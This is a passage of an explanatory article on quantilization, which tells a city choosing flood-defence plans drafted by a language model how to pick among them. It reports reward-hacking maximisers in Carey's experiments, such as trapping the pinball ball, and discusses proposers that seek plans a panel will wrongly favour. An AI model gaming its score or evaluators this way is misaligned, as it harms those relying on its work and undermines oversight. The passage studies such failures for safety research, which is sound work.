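| Random choice from the top 10% | 83% | 1.13 | 0.23 |

Best-of-100 has a higher win rate than best-of-10 and the same win rate as the quantilizer, but its expected quality is the worst of the three, and would be far worse if the barrier did more damage. A developer who tuned n to maximise the win rate would choose the longer list and see no sign of the lower expected quality.

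Sriraman and Block acknowledge this, explaining that the earlier paper's bad cases for best-of-n rely on rare but very important outputs, which hardly affect the win rate. They also prove that if quality has no upper limit, an evaluator can rank almost every pair correctly while the loss in expected quality is arbitrarily large. This holds for any selection rule, including theirs. Win rate is a reasonable measure for a chatbot's replies, where one poor answer does little harm, but a city choosing flood defences needs to know how bad the losing plans are.

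### If the proposer isn't safe

The quantilizer's guarantee limits expected harm to a multiple of the expected harm from a random draft, so the random draft's expected harm has to be small. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to choosing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected it. But the paper also raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from.

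Taylor's original source of plans was human behaviour, which has a track record, but a language model's drafts may not have one. If a tenth of the drafts share a hidden flaw that the panel likes, the top 10% could all be flawed. A proposer that searches privately for plans the panel will like creates the same problem, because the city no longer sees ordinary drafts.

Training the proposer on approved plans undermines the guarantee more with each round. Suppose the city always chooses from the top 10%, and each round of training copies the chosen plans perfectly. The river-trapping barrier starts at one draft in 1,000. It makes up 1% of drafts after one round, 10% after two, and all of them after three. Each round stays within the tenfold limit, but after three rounds the barrier is a thousand times as common as it was under the original proposer.

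*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related guarantee based directly on the number of bad options. It considers a system that explores every available situation, then settles at random in one where it observed a high reward. Suppose 100 situations have observed rewards of at least 0.9 out of 1, and at most five of those readings are false. Even if the true reward in those five is zero, the system's expected reward is at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. If 95 of the readings were false, the same calculation would guarantee only 0.045.

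### Hidden benefits as well as hidden harms

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens when a score misses benefits as well as harms. Carey treats true performance as the visible score plus a hidden part, and assumes only that the hidden part isn't too bad on average across the demonstrations, which here correspond to the proposer's drafts. The rule with the best guarantee then depends on what the hidden part can be:

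- If hidden benefits are limited but hidden harms are not, the best guarantee comes from a quantilizer.
- If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, it comes from either taking the top-rated plan or picking a draft at random.
- If neither is limited, only a random draft has any guarantee.

For the last case, suppose half the drafts would cause 500 million euros of damage that the panel can't foresee, and the other half would prevent as much. A draft picked at random from all of them does no harm on average. But because the panel's marks don't reflect either effect, the top 10% might contain only damaging plans, with no beneficial ones to balance them. MIRI likewise warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

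If the city were choosing a small trial that could at worst waste the trial's budget, any hidden harm would be limited, and the city could reasonably build the top-rated plan.

### Choosing q

Even in the favourable case, the city has to choose q, and the right value depends on how often the proposer writes harmful plans. If the barrier is ten standard deviations below average and turns up once in 1,000 drafts, the best choice is roughly the top 4%, which gives an expected quality of 1.24. If it turns up once in 100 drafts, the top 4% gives −1.3, and choosing from the top 50% would be safer, with an expected quality of 0.36. The city couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart by checking 100 random drafts.

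Experience could mislead the city about how low to set q. *Embedded Agency* describes this setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, while the risk rises until a "possibly sudden" failure. A city that lowered q from 10% to 1% would usually get better plans. But with the one-in-1,000 barrier among the drafts, it would pick a harmful plan in one competition out of ten instead of one in a hundred, and it might run several competitions before that happened.

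Some harms are so large that no useful q makes the risk worth taking. Choosing from the top 10% instead of taking a random draft gains the city about 1.2 standard deviations but adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of building the barrier. If the barrier is more than about 137 standard deviations below average, the random draft is the better choice. If even the random draft's one-in-1,000 chance of that much harm is unacceptable, the city shouldn't build this proposer's plans without a better way of finding the dangerous ones.

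### Several choices in a row

The tenfold limit applies to one choice. Suppose the city chooses each of five independent parts of its plan at random from the top 10%. If each part does separate harm, the total expected harm is at most ten times that of a random draft. But some harm may come from a combination of parts, such as a barrier that is dangerous only with one type of pump and one set of evacuation routes. The five limits then multiply, and a combination that involves all five parts could become 100,000 times as likely.

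To keep the overall limit at ten, the city would have to choose each part from its top 63%. If the parts matter equally and their scores follow a bell curve, the whole plan's score would average 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing from the top 10% of complete plans would raise that average to 1.8 with the same limit. So a city worried about dangerous combinations does better to quantilize whole plans, but this conflicts with the case for taking small steps that it can revise as results come in.

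A chosen plan can also hand later decisions to something that isn't a quantilizer. For example, a plan might install an automatic system that operates the floodgates to get the best possible readings. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will seldom choose such a plan if it has a very low probability under the starting distribution. But *Embedded Agency* warns that a quantilizing system has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other systems.

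### Experiments with games

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a discussion forum, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is too pessimistic for choosing among finished drafts, since the city only has to sort its list and pick one of the top plans at random. Building a system that acts this way over many steps is harder, and Carey's experiments show some of the difficulty.

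Carey used three tasks in which the visible score differed from what the designer wanted:

- In Mountain Car, a car had to reach a finish line, but the visible score rewarded being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot had to stay up and move forward, but the visible score rewarded leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the visible score was the game's own, and the designer also wanted to prevent a trick that keeps the ball bouncing between two bumpers.

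Each quantilizer learned to imitate the best-scoring fraction of recordings of people playing. Carey compared each quantilizer with a system that imitated all the recordings and with one trained to maximise the visible score. The maximiser exploited the score in every task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

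The quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only when they learned from the top 1% of recordings. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore overstates the results. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, because its hidden part could only be a penalty.

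Imperfect copying may explain some of this. The guarantee assumes that the system draws exactly from the top fraction, but Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of recordings. The top 1% contained about 38 of the 3,835 recordings for Hopper and about four of the 380 for Video Pinball.
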